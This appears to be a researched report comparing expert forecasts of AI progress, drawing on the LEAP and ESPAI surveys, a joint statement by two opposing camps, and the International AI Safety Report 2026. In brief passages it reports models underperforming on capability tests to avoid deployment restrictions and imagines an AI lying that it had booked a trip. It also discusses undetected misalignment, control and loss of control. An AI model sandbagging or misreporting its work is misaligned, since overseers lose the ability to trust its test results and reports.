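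Narayanan also thinks people use the term for very different achievements. At one extreme, an AI proposes small changes to a model, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", a grander version of the automated tuning developers have used for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. The AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher falls between these, since it has to replace only one company's research staff.

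In the keynote, Narayanan doubted the stronger kind mainly because AI does best where it can check its answers, and nobody knows how to test for creativity. He granted a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of mathematical puzzles, but said that language models seemed nowhere near the great leaps of human invention. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a column in *Quanta Magazine*, that two months later 10,000 OpenAI agents directed by mathematicians resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) could list the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among the problems AI had solved.

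These results make his exceptions look much less narrow. They fit his view that AI excels where it can check its work, since a proof either holds or fails, but they make it harder to infer from that view that AI lacks creativity. An AI that can check its answers may be able to discover by search what would have taken a person great imagination. AI research is only partly checkable, because a company can measure whether a model runs faster but has more trouble judging whether a new line of research is worth pursuing. Narayanan's team has been testing this by giving agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have studied but not yet published on. Those researchers then judge the agents' work.

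The proofs are much less relevant to the argument about diffusion, because proving a theorem doesn't require customers, clinical trials or changes in the law. In October 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result, Narayanan still defended the wider thesis on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), arguing that past technological revolutions offer a guide to this one.

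## What expert panels and superforecasters expect

Many forecasters belong to neither camp, and in large surveys their typical answers fall between the two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run the most detailed of these surveys, LEAP, since June 2025. LEAP's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

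Murphy, Narayanan and colleagues chose prominent experts because they wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of AI researchers. The public group is largely made up of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute reweights their answers to match the American population. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and experts' written explanations averaged 92 words. The institute plans to keep surveying the panel through 2028, by which time it will be able to score many of the short-range forecasts.

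### What the panel expected in 2025

The first three waves covered general progress, science, and adoption. The median expert expected large increases on nearly every measure.

| Measure | Level at the time | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% | 18% | – |
| US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 0.27% | 20% | – |
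| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| Global private investment in AI per year | $130 billion | $260 billion | – |

The public expected less on most questions, for example 10% of work hours and 12% of ride-hailing trips. But even the experts were far more cautious than the leaders of the main AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The median expert still expected American white-collar employment to grow by 2030, but by 2% rather than the 6.8% that the existing trend implied.

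The typical expert gave a 75% chance that AI would assist at least 9% of work hours in 2030. Murphy and colleagues call this more than a fourfold increase, because the panellists had seen a starting figure of 2%. The economists who produced that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. From the midpoint, 9% is a little more than double, and from the top of the range it is an increase of only about a third. Panellists might also have given higher forecasts if they had seen the newer figure, so nobody can simply rescale their answers. Even so, the typical expert was fairly confident that AI would assist more work in 2030 than in 2024.

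The experts disagreed sharply on some questions. A quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share at 10% or less. The panel also estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert gave 60%, the top quarter more than 81%, and the bottom quarter less than 30%. OpenAI's agents resolved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, about a year after these forecasts.

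An expert's profession explains very little of this disagreement. The institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly implied faster progress. Of the 408 differences tested, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not consistently more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in industry were not consistently more optimistic than people in policy.

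People's expectations about AI may depend more on their employer than on their profession. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at Anthropic, where the study was done, and adults across the United States. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. A gap like this could easily go undetected in LEAP, because only 20 of its 76 industry experts work at one of five leading AI companies. The survey of Anthropic can't show whether working there makes people expect rapid progress or people who already expect it are more likely to apply.

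### A question about votes, reported as a probability

To compare the panel with the company leaders, Murphy and colleagues wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can plan and book a week-long family holiday. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms any human software engineer, and does years' worth of research in days or weeks.

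The panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average they answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The first release of the paper reported these answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, although the panellists had not said how likely they thought each scenario was.

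A share of votes and a probability can be very different numbers. Someone who is certain that the moderate scenario will win, but expects 23% of the panel to disagree and choose the rapid one, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress almost no chance. More generally, let p be the probability of rapid progress, let a be the share of the panel that would choose the rapid scenario if rapid progress happened, and let b be the share that would choose it even if it did not. The expected share is then

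s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This equals p for every value of p only if a is 1 and b is 0, meaning the whole panel always recognizes rapid progress and never sees it where there is none. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.15, a share of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 15%. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.05, it corresponds to about 33%. The panellists did not estimate a or b, so their answers are not enough to determine which probability they had in mind.

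The institute asked in this way because no outside fact determines which of three stories best matches the world, but in 2030 it can count the panel's votes and reward the people who predicted them accurately. Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and by early December the institute had corrected the paper and its public summary without changing the experts' answers. Both now report that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

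The question also limited panellists to three scenarios, so someone who expected AI to stall completely would still have had to choose the slow scenario as the closest match. We therefore can't conclude that every panellist expected at least as much progress as that scenario describes. People also disagreed about how much progress that was. One critic thought the scenario came close to AGI, while some panellists believed AI had already reached the level it described.

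### How expectations had moved by spring 2026

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a better question about AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The outcome still depends on the panel's opinion, but the answer is a real probability of a single event. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

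The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

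These years assume that AGI arrives this century, but the median expert sees a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not around 2057, rather than 2050. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

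The AI Futures Project, by comparison, gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Definitions explain little of this difference, because LEAP's standard of skill is, if anything, slightly lower than TED-AI's. LEAP's requirement that most panellists agree could push its dates back, particularly if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people may not recognize AGI even in hindsight, but it seems unlikely to add decades. The median expert on the panel simply expects slower progress than the rapid-progress camp does.

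The panel also repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040, which allowed the institute to measure how views had changed over nine months. The answers use a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver:

- Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards.
- Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.
- Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.
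- Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, compared with 63% in the first wave. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and the public remained more conservative.

Comparing only the people who answered both times gives a cleaner measure of the change. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. These average changes were small, but 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by that much. The superforecasters' opinions changed most. In 2025, their most common choice for the likeliest level was credit cards, and by spring 2026 it was electricity.

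The scale doesn't measure speed, except through its 2040 deadline. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was an example of Level 9 in the panel's first wave, but they could still choose a lower level for 2040. A forecaster who gives a low answer may therefore expect AI to take longer rather than to matter less.

The three groups agreed closely on near-term progress. METR's longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the forecast period left.

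They agreed much less about when AI would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the median member of the public in 2037. Together, the experts' two answers imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months, while going from there to eight hours in 2030 requires a doubling only every 29 to 39 months. Fithian's analysis gives some reason to expect slower gains on longer tasks, but a slowdown this large and sudden is a strong prediction, and the experts may not have noticed they were making it. They may have extended the trend for the near-term question and relied on general caution for the distant one.

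Superforecasters had been slightly more cautious than experts in 2025, but they now gave earlier dates for both AGI and the eight-hour tasks. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most, so superforecasters had more to correct than experts did.

Experts and superforecasters are also more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% expect the effect to be positive, as do 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Large majorities of experts and superforecasters think AI will make people better at solving problems, compared with just under half of the public. But about two thirds of both experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as do 50.9%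 of superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panellists in a later wave expected AI to deliver large gains in health and income. Yet in most groups, the median forecast for the world's average life satisfaction stayed nearly flat to 2040, whether panellists assumed slow or rapid progress. This forecast resembles the predetermined elements that planners look for, which are the same in every scenario, but the panellists' agreement adds little to the historical trend that many of them reasoned from. They noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved that trend, though rapid AI progress could be a larger shock than either.

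### How the wording of a question can move the date by decades

LEAP covers less than two years, while AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run ESPAI since 2016. ESPAI surveys researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers' expectations have continued to move earlier.

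In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance that they would by 2047, assuming that science continued without major disruption. A year earlier, the date for a 50% chance had been 2060.

But the date depends heavily on the question's wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in 2023 the researchers gave full automation an even chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years after their equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2022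 the gap was 104 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time firms would need to deploy the technology. The definition does not support this explanation, because it requires only that the machines could be built. Some respondents may have thought about deployment anyway. Others may have pictured a particular job, with its unwritten knowledge and awkward exceptions, and found it harder to imagine a machine doing all of it than doing "every task" in the abstract. Either way, the researchers do not seem to have a settled date in mind.

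AI Impacts also asks for dates in two ways. In one version, respondents give the year by which they think a milestone will have a certain chance of being feasible, such as 50%. In the other, they give the probability that it will be feasible by a stated year. Each person provides three pairs of year and probability. An analyst then has to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine thousands of curves into one, and there are several reasonable ways to do both.

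Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data, pooling the answers to the two definitions, and found a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The different wordings alone cannot explain the first figure. The published curve for high-level machine intelligence had reached 50% in 2047, so an equal-weight average of the two published curves would be at least 25% by then. His choices about fitting and combining the answers must also have mattered. He recommends reporting a range like this one instead of a single median year. A planner would do well to follow him, because the 2047 date comes from only one of two nearly equivalent questions, and the range at least shows how uncertain the survey's forecast is.

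ESPAI's 2047 is close to LEAP's 2047 and 2050 but doesn't confirm them, because the two surveys asked different questions. The ESPAI figure dates from 2023 and covers every task, including physical ones. The LEAP figures date from 2026, exclude physical work, and assume that the panel will recognize AGI this century. The large expert surveys also give later dates than other methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central dates in the 2030s.

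Some answers are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that researchers gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction across four wordings. Wording effects therefore have to be tested separately for each question. Dates for human-level AI are among the least stable results in this literature.

### Claims that hold across the groups

Very little of this agreement concerns what anyone should do. The closest example is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, a survey of foreign policy specialists published in July 2026. The respondents disagreed about almost everything, including how capable AI would be in 2035, but nearly all thought governments were failing to keep pace with it. They could agree on that and still want opposite policies.

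The claims below are ones that the typical member of each group accepts, although a minority in every group would reject them.

- AI will assist a larger share of American work in 2030 than it did in 2024. This is a floor. Even the public, the more cautious group, expected a clear increase.
- By 2040, AI will have mattered at least as much as credit cards. This is also a floor, and a low one. The average expected level was above 7 in every group, including the public.
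- AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work could arrive before 2100. This is an admission of possibility. LEAP's experts and superforecasters considered it likely, but the researchers who answered ESPAI's question about occupations did not reach even odds until 2116.
- AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. This is a shared central estimate, though superforecasters were almost evenly divided.
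- If AI becomes able to do much more of people's work, unemployment will be higher. This is a conditional. Sacher and colleagues found that both American workers and Anthropic staff expected more unemployment if they expected AI to do more of their own jobs, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. They differed mainly over how much of their work AI would be able to do.

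## What the two camps have agreed in writing

The survey panels' shared claims came from separate answers to questionnaires, and few of them concerned what anyone should do. In November 2025, leading members of the two opposing camps jointly wrote down what they both accepted, including several things they wanted companies and governments to do. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for the rapid-progress camp, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the normal-technology camp.

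### A failed search for disagreements

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, which also led to a report on automating AI research. Larsen and Kapoor attended, as did Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. They looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and recall in a footnote to the Asterisk text that they were "all quite surprised when the effort failed". Carlini wrote a first draft based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

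What each side expected at the time helps explain the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor write that members of the AI Futures Project often asked them what the world would look like in 2027, and that they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". Their opponents' median dates for strong AGI were then all 2030 or later. The two sides' predictions mostly diverged in the 2030s, so they had little to disagree about for 2027.

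For the same reason, the shared predictions coming true would do little to settle the larger dispute. An event should shift the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If both camps gave benchmark saturation an 80% chance, the ratio is one, and saturation favours neither. The signatories ended by calling for measurements that could show early which future was coming, and said they were still working on some together. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a way to test AI in realistic settings, but none of the three rapid-progress signatories is among its 18 authors.

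| The signatories agree that | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|
| 1. AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI | Conditional, partly true by definition |
| 2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Conditional, partly true by definition |
| 3. Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon | Prediction |
| 4. AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Possibility, then prediction |
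| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Floor |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Present condition |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Action |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting help | Action |
| 9. Governments must build expertise in AI | Action |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Action |
| 11. Secret, rapid AI progress would be bad, and governments should watch for it | Conditional, then action |

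None of the eleven is a shared central estimate. The only medians in the statement are the rapid-progress camp's own.

### Normal until strong AGI

The signatories expect that, before strong AGI, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks. Similarly, they expect that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so overall progress would speed up, "but not dramatically so". Industries would hand work to AI slowly, as they came to trust it and built the systems needed to use it. Strong AGI would change this because, by definition, it would learn new tasks at least as well as the best people do, so workers could no longer switch to tasks it had not yet learned.

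Much of this follows from the definition of strong AGI, since people keep some advantage until it arrives and have little left afterwards. The claim about research goes beyond the definition by ruling out a world in which AI well short of strong AGI makes research many times faster.

The rapid-progress signatories weakened this claim in a footnote. They think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if a long time passes between AI matching top humans at most jobs and matching them at nearly all. This exception is large because they expect a superhuman AI researcher before strong AGI. If such a system transformed AI research, they could say the footnote had allowed for it.

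Kapoor and Narayanan made a bigger concession when they accepted that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or lost its use. The concession covers only the next decade, and they think their framework could still help if strong AGI arrived by a more gradual route. It also applies only if someone deploys strong AGI as well as developing it, and they don't think a laboratory can produce it without feedback from the real world. If a company announced strong AGI in 2028, the two sides might still disagree about whether the concession applied.

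### Predictions for the rest of the decade

The signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, as well as on all three versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure general intelligence. They also thought a single system could do this without separate tuning for each test. Anyone who expected AI progress to stall in 2025 would have refused to sign. By April 2026, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a blog version of the paper by Kapoor and his co-authors, started from the observation that models had begun to saturate most major benchmarks.

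The two sides disagree about what high scores mean. Kapoor and Narayanan think the benchmarks often test the wrong skill, so an AI could solve every problem in SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs and requests, without being able to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In *at a glance*, they list a June 2026 essay called *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, so they still held this view after scores had risen.

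Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is an important gap between AI's benchmark scores and its usefulness, but they dispute its size. They treat two benchmarks, RE-Bench for AI research engineering and HCAST for software work, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The two camps therefore agree on the scores but not on how useful AI is, which is what most people would want to learn from them.

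The signatories' standard for simple tasks was a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time for a flight to Paris but wouldn't book one to London. They wouldn't have been that surprised if AI at the end of 2029 sometimes got lost on the airline's website, failed to book anything, and then lied that it had. The rapid-progress side thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to take much longer.

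The signatories expected AI to be reliable enough wherever a person could reasonably check the result, but thought that people might still be unable to use it in 2029 for jobs that demanded very high assurance. They agreed only that this was possible, which commits them to little, but their reasoning is more useful. Rare errors take many forms, and an AI can do a task well on average while its worst failures are worse than any person's. A planner can infer from this which uses are likely to come late, though not when.

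All five also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world at the start of that year to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The rapid-progress side agreed "only barely". Suppose Kokotajlo gave strong AGI before 2029 a 40% chance and Kapoor gave it 2%. Both could say "probably not". But if it did arrive by then, the odds would shift twentyfold towards Kokotajlo's view (0.40/0.02), while if it didn't, they would shift only about 1.6-fold towards Kapoor's (0.98/0.60). Its arrival before 2029 is therefore one of the sharpest available tests between the two camps, even though both call it unlikely. The rapid-progress side had largely dropped this view within a year, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

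Both sides agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and neither had to concede much to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, just as the Industrial Revolution led machines to take over most physical ones, with people still controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI would have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution, and within a decade. The two sides could probably have agreed on a much stronger claim if it had no deadline. Only people who expect AI to fade into a niche would dispute the one they chose.

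### Alignment and the agreed actions

The signatories agree that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems. They predict that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to avoid giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe. A developer who thought that passing today's safety tests was enough to trust a model would have to reject this position. The signatories also support research, including monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, studying how models work internally, and finding ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check.

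They also agree that alignment should not be the last or only line of defence, but for nearly opposite reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor had written two months earlier that controlling AI without aligning it does not "even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. The AI Futures Project lists six of their theses that it rejects, including the claim that such control is sufficient. If alignment research fell behind while capabilities kept advancing, the rapid-progress camp would have much more reason than Kapoor and Narayanan to want companies to stop building more capable models.

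The point about critical systems also depends on its wording. Its heading says that AI "must not" control them, with no time limit, but the text below refers only to current AI. The examples given are nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decision-making. In a footnote, the rapid-progress signatories add that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown it to be aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan, who fear AI less, expect people to stay in control. The two camps firmly agree for now, but that could change as soon as a developer claimed to have shown this.

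The signatories were most definite about transparency, and neither side attached a reservation. They think governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their safety measures, and developers should publish detailed reports explaining why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside researchers who test AI for safety should get legal safe harbours. These positions are incompatible with keeping disclosure voluntary. The signatories don't specify what should happen when an auditor finds a problem, and the two camps might start to disagree there.

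By comparison, hardly anyone would oppose building government expertise. The signatories do give some detail, such as having governments evaluate models that affect national security and organize defences that AI companies cannot put in place themselves. They welcome the spread of AI because it brings immediate benefits, teaches people about the technology and can help defenders, for example against cyberattacks, but they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible". Given that qualification and the word "generally", only people who oppose wide use of AI altogether would disagree with this point, and it does not settle how quickly anyone should deploy strong AGI.

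Finally, both sides think that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous, because outsiders could neither oversee the work nor coordinate a response. They disagree most deeply about whether automating AI research would set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid succession of such gains. But both want companies to disclose capability trends, the rules they try to instil in their models, their alignment and control methods, and any safety incidents. They think disclosure would help even if no explosion ever came, so they do not need to agree on its probability before acting.

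Narayanan and Kapoor consider such agreement on policy more important than agreement in beliefs, though they warn that even relatively easy measures will be "a huge challenge in practice". The signatories did not try to determine whether these measures deserve priority over others.

### What the wider expert community treats as settled

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) aims to summarize what a much larger group than the five signatories knows and disputes. The series began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and this edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The report lists China among those countries but not the United States, where most of the leading models come from.

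Both camps contributed to the text. Kapoor belonged to the writing group, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Lifland was an informal reviewer. But contributors did not have to endorse it, and its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. It is therefore weaker evidence of what any one contributor believes than a statement they signed.

In the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), 96 experts wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". A year later, Bengio and colleagues still recorded differences over how fast capabilities would improve, how severe the risks might become and whether safeguards would be adequate. But they found "a high degree of convergence" on three core findings:

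- AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated.
- The evidence for several risks has grown substantially.
- Current ways of managing risk are improving but insufficient.

Opinions may have converged less than the change in tone between the editions suggests. The second edition omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, so its contributors had fewer subjects to disagree about. The core findings also contain no quantities, so a member of either camp could accept that progress had exceeded many experts' expectations without changing a forecast for 2035.

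The writers report that most experts agreed on what AI could do at the end of 2025. It could converse fluently in many languages, write and debug code for narrow tasks, solve exam-style mathematics and science problems at graduate level, and help with research. Most also agreed that it could not carry out multi-day projects on its own, very reliably avoid false statements, do useful housework through a robot, or solve mathematical problems that required novel insight. Such a list is easy to check but goes out of date quickly, as the limit on mathematics did before the year was over.

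### What they leave open

Bengio and colleagues find little consensus about where capabilities are heading. They present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and treat all four as plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls, and AI can quickly do tasks that take people hours but still needs close human support. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI can do many month-long professional tasks under high-level direction. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

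The OECD pairs each scenario with a historical precedent. For instance, the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. These examples show that both patterns occur, but not which one AI will follow.

The scenarios mainly describe what AI can do, so they don't divide neatly between the two camps. The normal-technology camp could accept the third scenario and perhaps much of the fourth, and still expect the economy to take decades to adjust. Bengio and colleagues treat the speed of adoption as a separate dispute. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release, while medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years before widespread use. Some experts expect such delays to shrink once organizations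 see clear gains, and others think institutions inherently take years to adapt.

Experts also disagree about whether AI will greatly accelerate its own development. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20%, and the median superforecaster 8%. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI removes, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Experts disagree most about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. Some consider this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

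### Where the two documents overlap

The signatories agree most clearly that test scores can differ from real performance, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The study supports the signatories' shared view, but it doesn't show how far AI is from automating a programmer's job, which they dispute.

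On reliability, Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could not yet perform complex tasks such as planning and booking travel. The signatories acknowledged that a similar weakness might last until the end of 2029. However, someone could accept both statements and still expect the problem to disappear within months.

Both groups also describe alignment as unsolved. The international report adds experimental support for the signatories' worry about evaluations. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower on capability tests after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment. If a model can do this, a good test result is weaker evidence that it is safe.

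The two documents differ more over what to do. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders know too little about advanced AI because developers keep information about training data and safety problems to themselves, and because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. The signatories want governments to require disclosure, but the international report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues write that keeping AI out of critical systems reduces its benefits, while letting it in increases the danger if safeguards prove inadequate. The signatories want to keep current AI from controlling these systems autonomously. They are also more positive about using AI for defence, while Bengio and colleagues warn that tools for finding software flaws can help attackers too.

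The signatories' forecasts about strong AGI have no close counterpart in the international report. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will be comparable to human-level remote workers by 2030, but they don't say how likely this is. Their view is compatible with both "probably not before 2029" and a forecast of 2028.

The shared points should not count as independently confirmed, since three of the signatories contributed to both documents, and both documents drew on evidence available in 2025. However, the international report had to get past a wider range of critics. Its senior advisers included Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has predicted modest economic gains from AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

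## Whether automated AI research leads to runaway progress

Both camps accept that AI already helps people build better AI. They disagree about whether this help will compound until progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow. The answer affects how long governments have to prepare and most other decisions about AI, so this is the first critical uncertainty a planner has to face.

It was also the main subject of the CSET workshop that led to the joint statement. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), participants accepted that researchers at the leading companies already use their best models to develop the next ones, often before the public has access, and most expected this to increase. One researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. There was also broad consensus that an intelligence explosion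 is possible and that people should start preparing now, but this leaves open how likely an explosion is.

### Four models of the same process

Participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four models of how it might go.

In the model of compounding productivity, AI at first does a small share of the research and makes it perhaps 20% more productive. This leads to better AI, which can do a larger share, and research becomes 10 times as productive, then 100, then 1,000. Progress soon overcomes any bottlenecks, and human involvement falls towards zero.

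Capabilities can also level off fairly early, even as AI takes over more and more of the research, if each round of research improves AI too little to drive the next. In the AI Futures Project's equations, something like this happens when research taste improves too slowly to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

The third model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about how much a system gains when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

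1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, making it about 5.3 times as fast overall. Even if AI does that part instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. In this model, people stay closely involved because AI never learns to do the remaining work, such as devising whole new research programmes.

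This model differs from compounding productivity in assuming that p stops rising. When s is very large, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the formula's limit from 10 to 100, and raising it to 99.9% raises the limit to 1,000. Someone who expects an explosion can therefore accept Amdahl's law and reject only the assumption about p.

In the expanding pie model, p is hard to raise because, as AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If the project above needed another 10 days of such work, it would take 20 days rather than 10. Progress might still be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

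### Evidence from inside two companies

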